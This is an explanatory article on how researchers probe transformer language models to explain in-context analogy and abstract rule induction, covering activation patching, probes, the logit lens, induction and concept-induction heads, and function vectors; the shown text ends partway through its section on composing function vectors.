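# How language models carry out analogy and abstract rule induction in context: the internal mechanisms

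## What is being explained, and how researchers look inside a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Give such a model a few worked examples in its prompt and it will often carry on the task they illustrate, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay exactly as they were. Researchers call this in-context learning. Analogies and abstract rules are among the things a model can pick up this way, and one short prompt of each kind is enough to show what needs explaining. Here is the analogy:

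> hot → cold, big → small, clean →

A competent model answers "dirty". The word "opposite" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to find the relation that links hot to cold and big to small, carry it to the end of the prompt, and apply it to "clean". The second prompt follows a rule:

> iron seven iron, cloud left cloud, paper since

The right continuation is "paper". The pattern is ABA, an identity rule, meaning it is defined only by which items are the same. Under the rival rule ABB, the first group would have read "iron seven seven". The unfinished third group fits either rule, so the model must infer the rule from the first two groups and apply it to a group that shares no word with them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, 2,000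 prompts of this type filled with randomly drawn English word pieces. The model answered 95% of them correctly.

Random words matter because a model might complete the antonym prompt largely by word association. "Clean" and "dirty" often appear near each other in text, so the model might favour "dirty" for that reason, with the examples doing little more than making "clean water" a less likely continuation. No comparable association leads from "paper since" back to "paper", so remembered links between words cannot supply the answer. Random words do not make the pattern itself new, however, because written text is full of repeating patterns.

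In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues tested abstract rule induction in seven-month-old infants. They played each infant about two minutes of synthetic speech that followed a single pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga", "li na li"), then tested the infant on new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of 16 infants attended longer to the pattern that broke the rule. Infants could have done this just by noticing doubled syllables, so a later experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a doubled syllable. All 16 infants in that experiment attended longer to the pattern that broke the rule. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules over variables, which a popular type of simple neural network failed to do in their simulations.

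There are two competing hypotheses about how language models solve analogy and rule-induction problems. Under relational abstraction, the model computes a representation of the relation (such as oppositeness, or "the third item is the same as the first") that stays the same when the items change, and it uses that representation to answer. Under familiarity-based retrieval, the model answers from associations between particular items or formats that it learned in training, without computing the relation. A model could do some of both, which is one reason why a score of 95% can't show how it reached its answers and why researchers study its internal computations.

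### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, dozens of them in the models discussed here. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something deletes it.

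Each layer has two types of component. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen there. For the vector $h_\ell$ that leaves layer $\ell$ at a given position, the update is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

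where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head in the layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, which in the standard design takes its input after the heads have added theirs. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Its value to researchers lies in the plus signs. The final vector is a sum of contributions from named components, so one can ask what any one of them contributed, or swap it for something else.

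An attention head works by matching. From the residual stream at the current position it computes a query $q$, and from every position that it can see (the current one and those before it, never later ones) a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives each position $i$ a score:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a = W_O \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

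Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by the matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is determined separately from what it copies. A head can compare tokens by identity yet copy something else, such as their positions, and the circuit that Yang and colleagues propose for ABA rules depends on this.

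After the last layer, a step called unembedding multiplies the final vector by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model makes such a prediction at every position, but for the antonym prompt the relevant one is at the final arrow. The evidence about the relation is at earlier positions, those of "hot", "cold", "big" and "small". Only attention can move that information to the final arrow, which is why most of the research described here focuses on attention heads.

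### Changing activations: patching and ablation

The numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer are its activations, and the most direct experiments overwrite some of them. Activation patching begins with two prompts. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, take the antonym prompt above as the clean one and pair it with a corrupted one:

> house → cold, eagle → small, clean →

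These examples share no relation, so the model has much less reason to say "dirty". The researchers run the model on many clean prompts and save the average output of a single head at the final position. They then run the corrupted prompt, overwrite that head's output with the saved average, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The head's score, its causal indirect effect, is the change in the probability of the right answer:

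$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{corrupted},\ a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}) - P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{corrupted})$$

The sweep then covers every head. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (weights), has 448 heads, and the largest Llama 2 model has 5,120. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to find a handful of heads whose summed outputs, called a function vector, carry the demonstrated task.

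A high score is evidence that the head's clean output is sufficient to push the model towards the answer when everything else stays as the corrupted prompt made it. But a corrupted prompt can still carry useful information. Todd and colleagues corrupted their prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples. Across six tasks, counting only queries that the model gets right with intact examples, GPT-J still answered 39.1% correctly after the shuffle, compared with 5.5% with no examples. The shuffled prompts evidently still convey a good deal, perhaps including what type of word to answer with. Patching cannot find the heads that carry this remaining information, because it is the same in both prompts.

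The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) emphasize in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If researchers patch from an antonym prompt into a synonym prompt, the result concerns which relation the model applies, whereas if they patch from English antonyms into French ones, it mostly concerns language. Neither result establishes anything about prompts the researchers didn't test.

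Patching can also run the other way. If putting a corrupted activation into the clean run makes "dirty" disappear, the clean activation was necessary. The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. Suppose two heads both signal "opposite" and a later component needs only one of them. Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back the answer, but corrupting either one in the clean run does no harm because the other still supplies the signal. If the later component needs both, restoring one head has no effect, while corrupting one ruins the answer. An experimenter who runs only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit. Also, when restoring a late component brings back the answer, that component may only be passing on what earlier components computed, because its saved output comes from a run in which they all processed the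 clean prompt.

Results also depend on the metric. Opiełka et al. and Todd et al. use probabilities, while Yang et al. use differences between logits. A component that adds 2 to the logit of "dirty" might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more. But a patch that merely damages the model can also increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which makes the patch appear to help the right answer. The experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) confirm that the choice of metric and of corruption method can change which components look important.

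Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a head's output to zero, or to its average over many varied inputs, and checks whether the model still outputs "dirty". If it doesn't, the answer depended on the head. But ablation removes everything the head contributes, which might be information about oppositeness, or equally about the arrow format or the fact that the text is in English. A sensible control is to ablate other heads in the same layers, as Yang and colleagues did, to see whether any damage of that size would have the same effect.

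Even if the model still says "dirty" after a head is disabled, that head may normally do most of the job. Models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that such redundancy is common enough that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Researchers also dispute how much even a clean intervention can prove about abstraction.

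### Reading activations: similarity, probes and the logit lens

Other methods examine what the activations contain without changing the computation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares activations in pairs. Opiełka and colleagues wrote 1,050 prompts covering seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended prompts in another language, and English multiple choice. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. They compared these similarities with the values a perfectly abstract head would produce, which are 1 when two prompts share a relation and 0 otherwise. The head's RSA score is the rank correlation between the two sets of values. In a high-scoring head, the output for an English antonym prompt is more similar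 to the output for a French or multiple-choice antonym prompt than to the output for an English plural prompt.

RSA can show that a head's outputs group by relation even when the prompt format changes, which patching alone does not test. But a head can also score well by tracking something correlated with the relation. Antonym prompts are mostly adjectives and plural prompts are all nouns, so a head that registered only parts of speech would still earn some of the score. A high score also does not show that later layers use the similarity. This is a practical concern, because in each of the four models that Opiełka and colleagues examined, none of the five heads with the highest RSA scores was among the five with the highest patching scores.

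A linear probe asks a narrower question. Collect the activation $h$ at the final arrow for many antonym prompts and many synonym prompts, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here training fits $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new prompts, the activation contains decodable information that separates antonym prompts from synonym prompts. That information may not be the relation itself, because a probe can use any difference between the two sets, including which words occur in them. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from its capacity to memorise. The standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

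Even a probe that passes the check shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing from $h$ the direction that the probe relies on and seeing whether the answer changes. A linear probe that fails may have missed information that a nonlinear probe could recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which nonlinear probes recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than linear ones did.

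The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and it needs no training.

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

On the antonym prompt, it shows at which layer "dirty" overtakes its competitors, and what those competitors were. Lincroft and colleagues report a case from a workshop for philosophy students. One student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several intermediate layers, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". A gendered analogy seems to have given way to a common word association, which would mean that the processes described by the two hypotheses competed within a single prompt. The student was rightly unsure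 how to draw any general conclusion from it.

This caution is warranted because middle layers need not store information in the form that the last layer uses, and the lens shows only what looks like a vocabulary item when read in that form. In some models the lens hardly works. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. To address this, the paper introduced the tuned lens, which trains a small translation step for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers also tend to promote very common words whatever the prompt. Finally, a word that ranks first at layer 10 may have no influence on the answer, and the model may rely on information that never surfaces as a word.

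### Which models the evidence comes from

All of these methods require reading a model's activations, and some also require overwriting them. Researchers outside the companies that build the strongest models can do this only with open-weight models. Todd and colleagues studied GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and Opiełka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion. Nearly all the evidence on analogy and rule induction comes from open-weight models, mostly with 2 to 72 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. Companies can study their own models, and Barez and colleagues describe the use of a method related to the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but researchers studying analogy and rule induction have seldom had that access.

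The tasks are small as well. Most of the experiments explain how a model chooses one token in one pass through the network, whereas a current model may write pages of reasoning before answering. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as one of the things current circuit methods handle badly. Because of these limits, we can conclude little about later models if Llama3-70B lacks a mechanism for abstract rules. But if it has one, then a transformer can acquire such a mechanism by learning to predict text, whatever later models do.

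## Induction heads: copying tokens and copying words

One of the simplest things a model can pick up from its prompt is that a sequence has started to repeat. Here four unrelated words begin again:

> lamp fox rain door lamp

The likely continuation is "fox", although nothing in English links "fox" to "lamp". In 2021 Elhage and colleagues worked out how transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs make this prediction.

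### A circuit of two heads

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "fox" then encodes both the current token, "fox", and the previous one, "lamp".

At the second "lamp", the query of an induction head in the second layer encodes "lamp". The head's keys come from the previous-token head's output, so the key at "fox" encodes "preceded by lamp". This key matches the query, so the head attends to "fox". The value there encodes "fox", so the head's output raises the logit of "fox". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

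One head could not do this alone, because the query has to match information about "lamp" in the vector at "fox", and that information is absent until an earlier head writes it there. Single-layer transformers therefore have no induction heads.

In larger models the weights are much harder to read, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, which is called prefix matching, and it must raise that token's logit, which is called copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give a common version of the prefix-matching score. For $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again, the score of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

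$$\mathrm{PrefixMatching}(\ell, j) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(\ell,j)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention weight from position $s+i$ to position $i+1$. With the four words above, $s$ is 4, and the term for $i=1$ is the attention from the second "lamp" (position 5) to "fox" (position 2). A head that always puts all its attention in the right place scores 1.

In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how complete this description is. Scherlis replaced the heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss (the model's prediction error) with the loss after ablating the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attention to exact matches of one token recovered only about 65%, and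 adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Even in these small models, exact matches therefore left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

The circuit is content-independent in a limited sense. It stores no list of word pairs, and it works the same way with four other words in place of those in the example. But it handles only the relation "came right after", and only when a token recurs.

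### Fuzzy induction

Olsson and colleagues made the much bolder proposal that large models contain heads that match approximately, completing [A\*][B\*] … [A] with [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. If that is right, an analogy could be a loose form of repetition, with "hot → cold" as the approximate precedent for "clean →".

Their evidence came from a few heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. While the model read a sentence in French or German, one head attended to the word that came next in the English version. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", in which the number stood for a combination of categories (month or colour, then animal or fruit). From the colon, this head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over all earlier lines. After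 "January bird" it attended mostly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" also contains the word "bird". Both heads also passed the test for literal induction, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94.

Olsson and colleagues called these cases anecdotal. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20 (on a scale from −1 to 1), and they guessed that its output needed further processing in later layers. The category head matches "January" with "April" presumably because training gave the two words similar vectors. This match is more abstract than token identity, but it depends on familiar content and would not help with words that share no category.

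The paper also proposed that induction heads, including fuzzy ones, account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Among 34 transformers, those with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. Ablations supported a causal role for induction heads in small models, but Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later found that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

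The evidence now weighs against this broader proposal. It initially gained support from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), in which Crosbie and Shutova reported that ablating 1% of induction heads substantially reduced performance on tasks demonstrated by a few examples. But some induction heads also help carry function vectors. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt left those heads intact and found that, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing the other induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

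Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one, HAPAX, they ignored the prediction error at the 31.7% of positions where copying the continuation of an earlier token pair would have given the right token. This largely suppressed induction. HAPAX's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended 66% below the ordinary model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen positions had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 training steps, so the reduced training signal alone cannot explain the difference.

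They then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model must produce the answer itself, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". HAPAX averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer appeared among the examples. With those cases excluded, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, which suggests that the ordinary model had been copying some of its answers. HAPAX also went through no abrupt change in training. These are small models with low scores, and HAPAX retained a little induction, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such tasks depend on the sudden formation of induction heads.

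The original correlation could have been so strong because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, so this measure mostly reflects copying. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only for tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared.

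Fuzzy matching itself is a separate matter, and there the evidence has become stronger.

### Two routes for copying

Translation is difficult for a head that copies one token at a time, because a word may have three tokens in French and two in English. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They took the idea from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish a route from letters to sounds and a route from whole words to meanings. Brain injury can damage one route and spare the other, as in a patient who read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

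To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts from random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing). After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by the first token of the word, "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so the model has no way to know that "ax" comes next. The researchers then patched in one head's clean output at the position just before the final "w", and measured whether "ax" became more likely after it. If so, the head had already carried information about a token two steps ahead. For a set $C$ of 1,024 names and other multi-token terms, where $c_2$ is the second token of term $c$, the score is

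$$\mathrm{ConceptCopying}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted},\, a_{\ell j} := a_{\ell j}^{\text{clean}}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

The score for ordinary induction heads, here called token induction heads, uses a set $R$ of random token strings instead of words, and measures the very next token, $r_1$:

$$\mathrm{TokenCopying}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted},\, a_{\ell j} := a_{\ell j}^{\text{clean}}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

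To test whether heads with high concept scores simply copy several tokens at once, whatever they are, the researchers measured each head's effect on the second token of a random string. The largest effects were at most a third as big as those for real words.

They applied both scores to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In each model, the heads that ranked highest on the two scores were largely different, and the scores were either unrelated or negatively correlated. Individual concept heads have tiny effects. The top one in Llama-2-7B adds only 0.0011 to the probability of the second token, about ten times as much as the runner-up. The scores are better used to choose candidates for further tests.

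The two types of head also attend to different places. Suppose the model is repeating a phrase and has reached the word before "windowpane", which Llama-2-7B splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Concept heads tend to attend to "ane", the word's last token, where earlier research found that models gather a word's meaning. In Llama-2-7B, a head's token-copying score correlates at 0.63 with its attention to the next token, and its concept-copying score correlates at 0.44 with its attention to the word's last token. Some heads attend to both.

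The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list that translated them into English, and asked for the tenth entry. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, and one used strings of nonsense tokens. They then ablated the top-scoring heads of each type. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense intact. Removing token heads made the copying of nonsense collapse, but the model could still do the three tasks that depend on meaning. It could still copy English words after either ablation, as one would expect if either type of head can do it.

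Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, though removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7B also hurt its copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9B, however, removing token heads damaged the meaning-based tasks too. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion, so Pythia's two routes may not have fully separated. The separation was also weaker for single-token words in Llama-2-7B.

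With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that the intact model copied word for word. The phrase "in many cases have caught myself borrowing a kind of opalescent light" became "I have caught myself many times borrowing from his fiery orb". Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop, rewrote it as different but equivalent code. These are individual examples, and 32 was chosen because it shows the effect well. Pythia's paraphrases were much poorer, and none of the other three models produced equivalent code. Still, it is hard to see how a model that could copy only tokens would restate a sentence in new words.

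In the antonym lists, "messy" is paired with "neat", and the model must give the opposite of the last word, an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. A concept head can copy the meaning of the last word, but something else has to turn that meaning into its opposite. Feucht and colleagues conclude that such tasks also need function-vector heads, and patching the two types of head between translation prompts supports this division of labour. In analogy, concept induction therefore supplies the item that a relation operates on, but not the relation itself.

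### Longer strings and related words

Researchers have found other heads that do more than match a single token. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from randomly generated automata, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from an automaton the model had never seen. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Together they recorded at each position the two tokens before it, so the head in layer 5 could match two tokens at once, completing ABC … AB with C. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, after the term for a string of $n$ tokens.

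An n-gram head makes fewer false matches than a basic induction head, but it still matches strings. A model that had inferred the automaton might attend to symbols produced from the same hidden state, but this head did not appear to. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were also closer to counts of what had followed the last two tokens than to the automaton's true probabilities (a distance of 0.21 compared with 0.36, where 0 means identical). Probes could recover some information about the hidden states, so the model may have represented more than is visible in its attention pattern.

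The heads described in Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, come closer to using relations. A semantic induction head attends to one word and raises the logit of another that is related to it. If a text says that a pen is used for writing, such a head attends to "pen" and promotes "writing". Among the 384 heads in InternLM2-1.8B, Ren and colleagues found 5 to 15 for each of seven relations, including "used for" and "part of". They replaced the related terms with single capital letters, mainly so that each would be one token. As a result, the model also could not recall which terms go together and had to rely on the surrounding text.

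But their measure takes the boost a head gives to tokens already in the text and calculates the share that goes to the related letter. A head that promotes capital letters in general would get part of that score. The measure also cannot show that a head would produce a word not yet in the text, such as "dirty". In another model, which they trained themselves, some of these heads strengthened at about the time the model began to solve classification tasks from examples. As with ordinary induction heads, that timing alone does not show that the heads helped cause the improvement.

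### When the query is new

Literal induction fails on both of the prompts that introduced the subject. In "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the two earlier arrows are followed by "cold" and "small", so a basic induction head will promote those words, which are both wrong. An n-gram head that looks for an earlier "clean →" won't find one.

The ABA prompt ("iron seven iron, cloud left cloud, paper since") is harder still, because the last token, "since", has not occurred before and an induction head has nothing to match. If the third group had been "cloud left" again, the head would have found "left" followed by "cloud" and given the right answer without using the rule. A test of rule induction therefore needs new tokens in the final group. A head that simply promoted recent words could make "paper" more likely, but it would do the same for "since", so it could not choose between ABA and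 ABB. Similarity of meaning does not help either, because "since" has no particular resemblance to "seven" or "left". All three words are the second item in their group, and Yang and colleagues propose that the heads they call symbolic induction heads match on this role.

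## Function vectors: how a demonstrated relation is stored

To complete "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model needs to represent that the examples pair opposites. In 2023 two groups independently found such a representation in a vector at the last position of the prompt. When researchers copy this vector into a prompt with no examples, the model often still does the task.

### The task vector

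The simpler method, from Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), is meant to separate working out the task from applying it to the query. For antonyms, one runs the model on the examples with a dummy query, such as "tall", in place of "clean", and saves the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer $L$ as the task vector. One then runs the model on "clean →" alone and replaces the state at the arrow, after the same layer, with the task vector. If the model outputs "dirty", the vector can't have contained that answer, because the vector came from a prompt without "clean". The later layers must have combined the task in the vector with the word in the short prompt.

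Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples, compared with 10 to 20% when they had neither examples nor the vector.

To test whether models rely on the task vector even when the prompt contains real examples, Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, LLaMA models gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples picked the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the models picked the first item 78% of the time. The later layers evidently take the task mostly from the vector.

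But a task vector is the whole state at one position, so it contains everything the first $L$ layers wrote there, including traces of the dummy query and the prompt's format. Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model builds it.

### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues asked which attention heads supply the task information. Their procedure has five steps, shown here for antonyms in GPT-J.

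1. Give the model 100 prompts, each with ten antonym pairs and a new query, and average each head's output at the final position. For a task $t$ with prompts $P_t$, the average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

2. Make 25 corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "dry".

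3. Run each corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$ with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record the head's causal indirect effect, the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. Suppose that "dirty" has a probability of 0.20 after the shuffled examples, and 0.25 once the head carries its average antonym output. The effect is then 0.05.

4. Do this for every head and for each of the 18 tasks in the set $\mathcal{T}$. Average each head's effects over the corrupted prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ of each task, then over the tasks, and rank the heads by the result, the average indirect effect:

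$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}\ \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\Big]$$

Most heads score close to zero and the best one in GPT-J about 0.053, so no single head does the job.

5. Take the ten highest-ranking heads, $\mathcal{A}$, and sum their average outputs on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector, and the researchers add it to the residual stream at the end of a new prompt:

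$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The same ten heads are used for every task. The vector for capital cities differs from the one for antonyms only because the heads produce different outputs on the two sets of prompts. At the final position, the heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". Todd and colleagues chose ten because adding more heads improved results little on most tasks. They used 20 heads for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the largest version.

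Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one query but keeps what the prompts share. An antonym vector can therefore also encode that the answer is a single English word, probably an adjective. The ranking in steps 3 and 4 doesn't filter this out, because it selects heads, and each selected head contributes its entire output.

### What the vector does in a new prompt

Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way up the network, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. They tested it on prompts with no examples and on prompts with shuffled examples, using six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

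| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten intact examples, so they measure how much of the examples' benefit the vector restores. They are also averages over tasks with very different results. With no examples, GPT-J's vector restored 83% of the correct answers for capital cities, 48% for antonyms and only 20% for past tenses. It did very little for synonyms and sentiment.

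In the same tests, Todd and colleagues tried adding the average of the whole residual stream, which resembles a task vector. GPT-J then reached only 9.5% with no examples, far below what Hendel and colleagues report. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the old state instead of adding to it, and they searched for the best layer. Both differences probably matter. Adding the average at layer 12 did better on antonyms, at 24.3%, but the function vector was still much more effective.

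The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. With the vector, GPT-J even continued "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with "correct", although the sentence called for a synonym. With the French vector, the model sometimes translated the word and then continued in French, which suggests that the vector encodes more than a mapping between words. However, Todd and colleagues added the vector at every new token in these tests, which kept pushing the output towards French.

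GPT-J's function vectors also worked in 20 other question-and-answer formats, averaging 40.0% accuracy without any examples. However, Opiełka and colleagues found failures when the format changed more drastically.

### A relation or a list of likely answers?

A function vector might do something much simpler than represent a relation. If the vector for capital cities just made all capitals more likely, the model could still pick "Paris" because of its association with "France", which would be familiarity-based retrieval.

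Todd and colleagues tested this by applying the unembedding to each vector, as in the logit lens. The capital-city vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among its top tokens, as the simple explanation predicts. The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but would seldom be the right answer. They then optimised a new vector to favour the same top 100 tokens in the same proportions, and injected it in place of the original.

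The results differ too much between the two tasks to generalise from one to the other. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so a list of likely words is far from sufficient. For capital cities, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, with wide variation between runs, so much of what looks like knowledge of the relation "capital of" can come from favouring the right kind of word.

Matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens restored accuracy on antonyms to 39.6%. This is weak evidence for the simple explanation, because a vector in GPT-J has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Matching every token's score therefore comes close to copying the vector itself, along with anything else it encodes.

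Adding the same fixed vector can turn "clean" into "dirty" and "dirty" into "clean", which needs a separate explanation. The vector has almost no effect when added in late layers, so it seems to trigger computation in the layers that follow rather than supply the answer directly.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks in separable parts, it should be possible to build a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They had vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). The capital of the last item (Paris) should then be

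$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{first-capital}} + v_{\text{last-copy}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

With this vector, GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for the ten examples themselves. But the composed vector for the antonym of the last item scored 7%, compared with 25% for examples, and the one for the last item's French translation scored 6%, compared with 45%.

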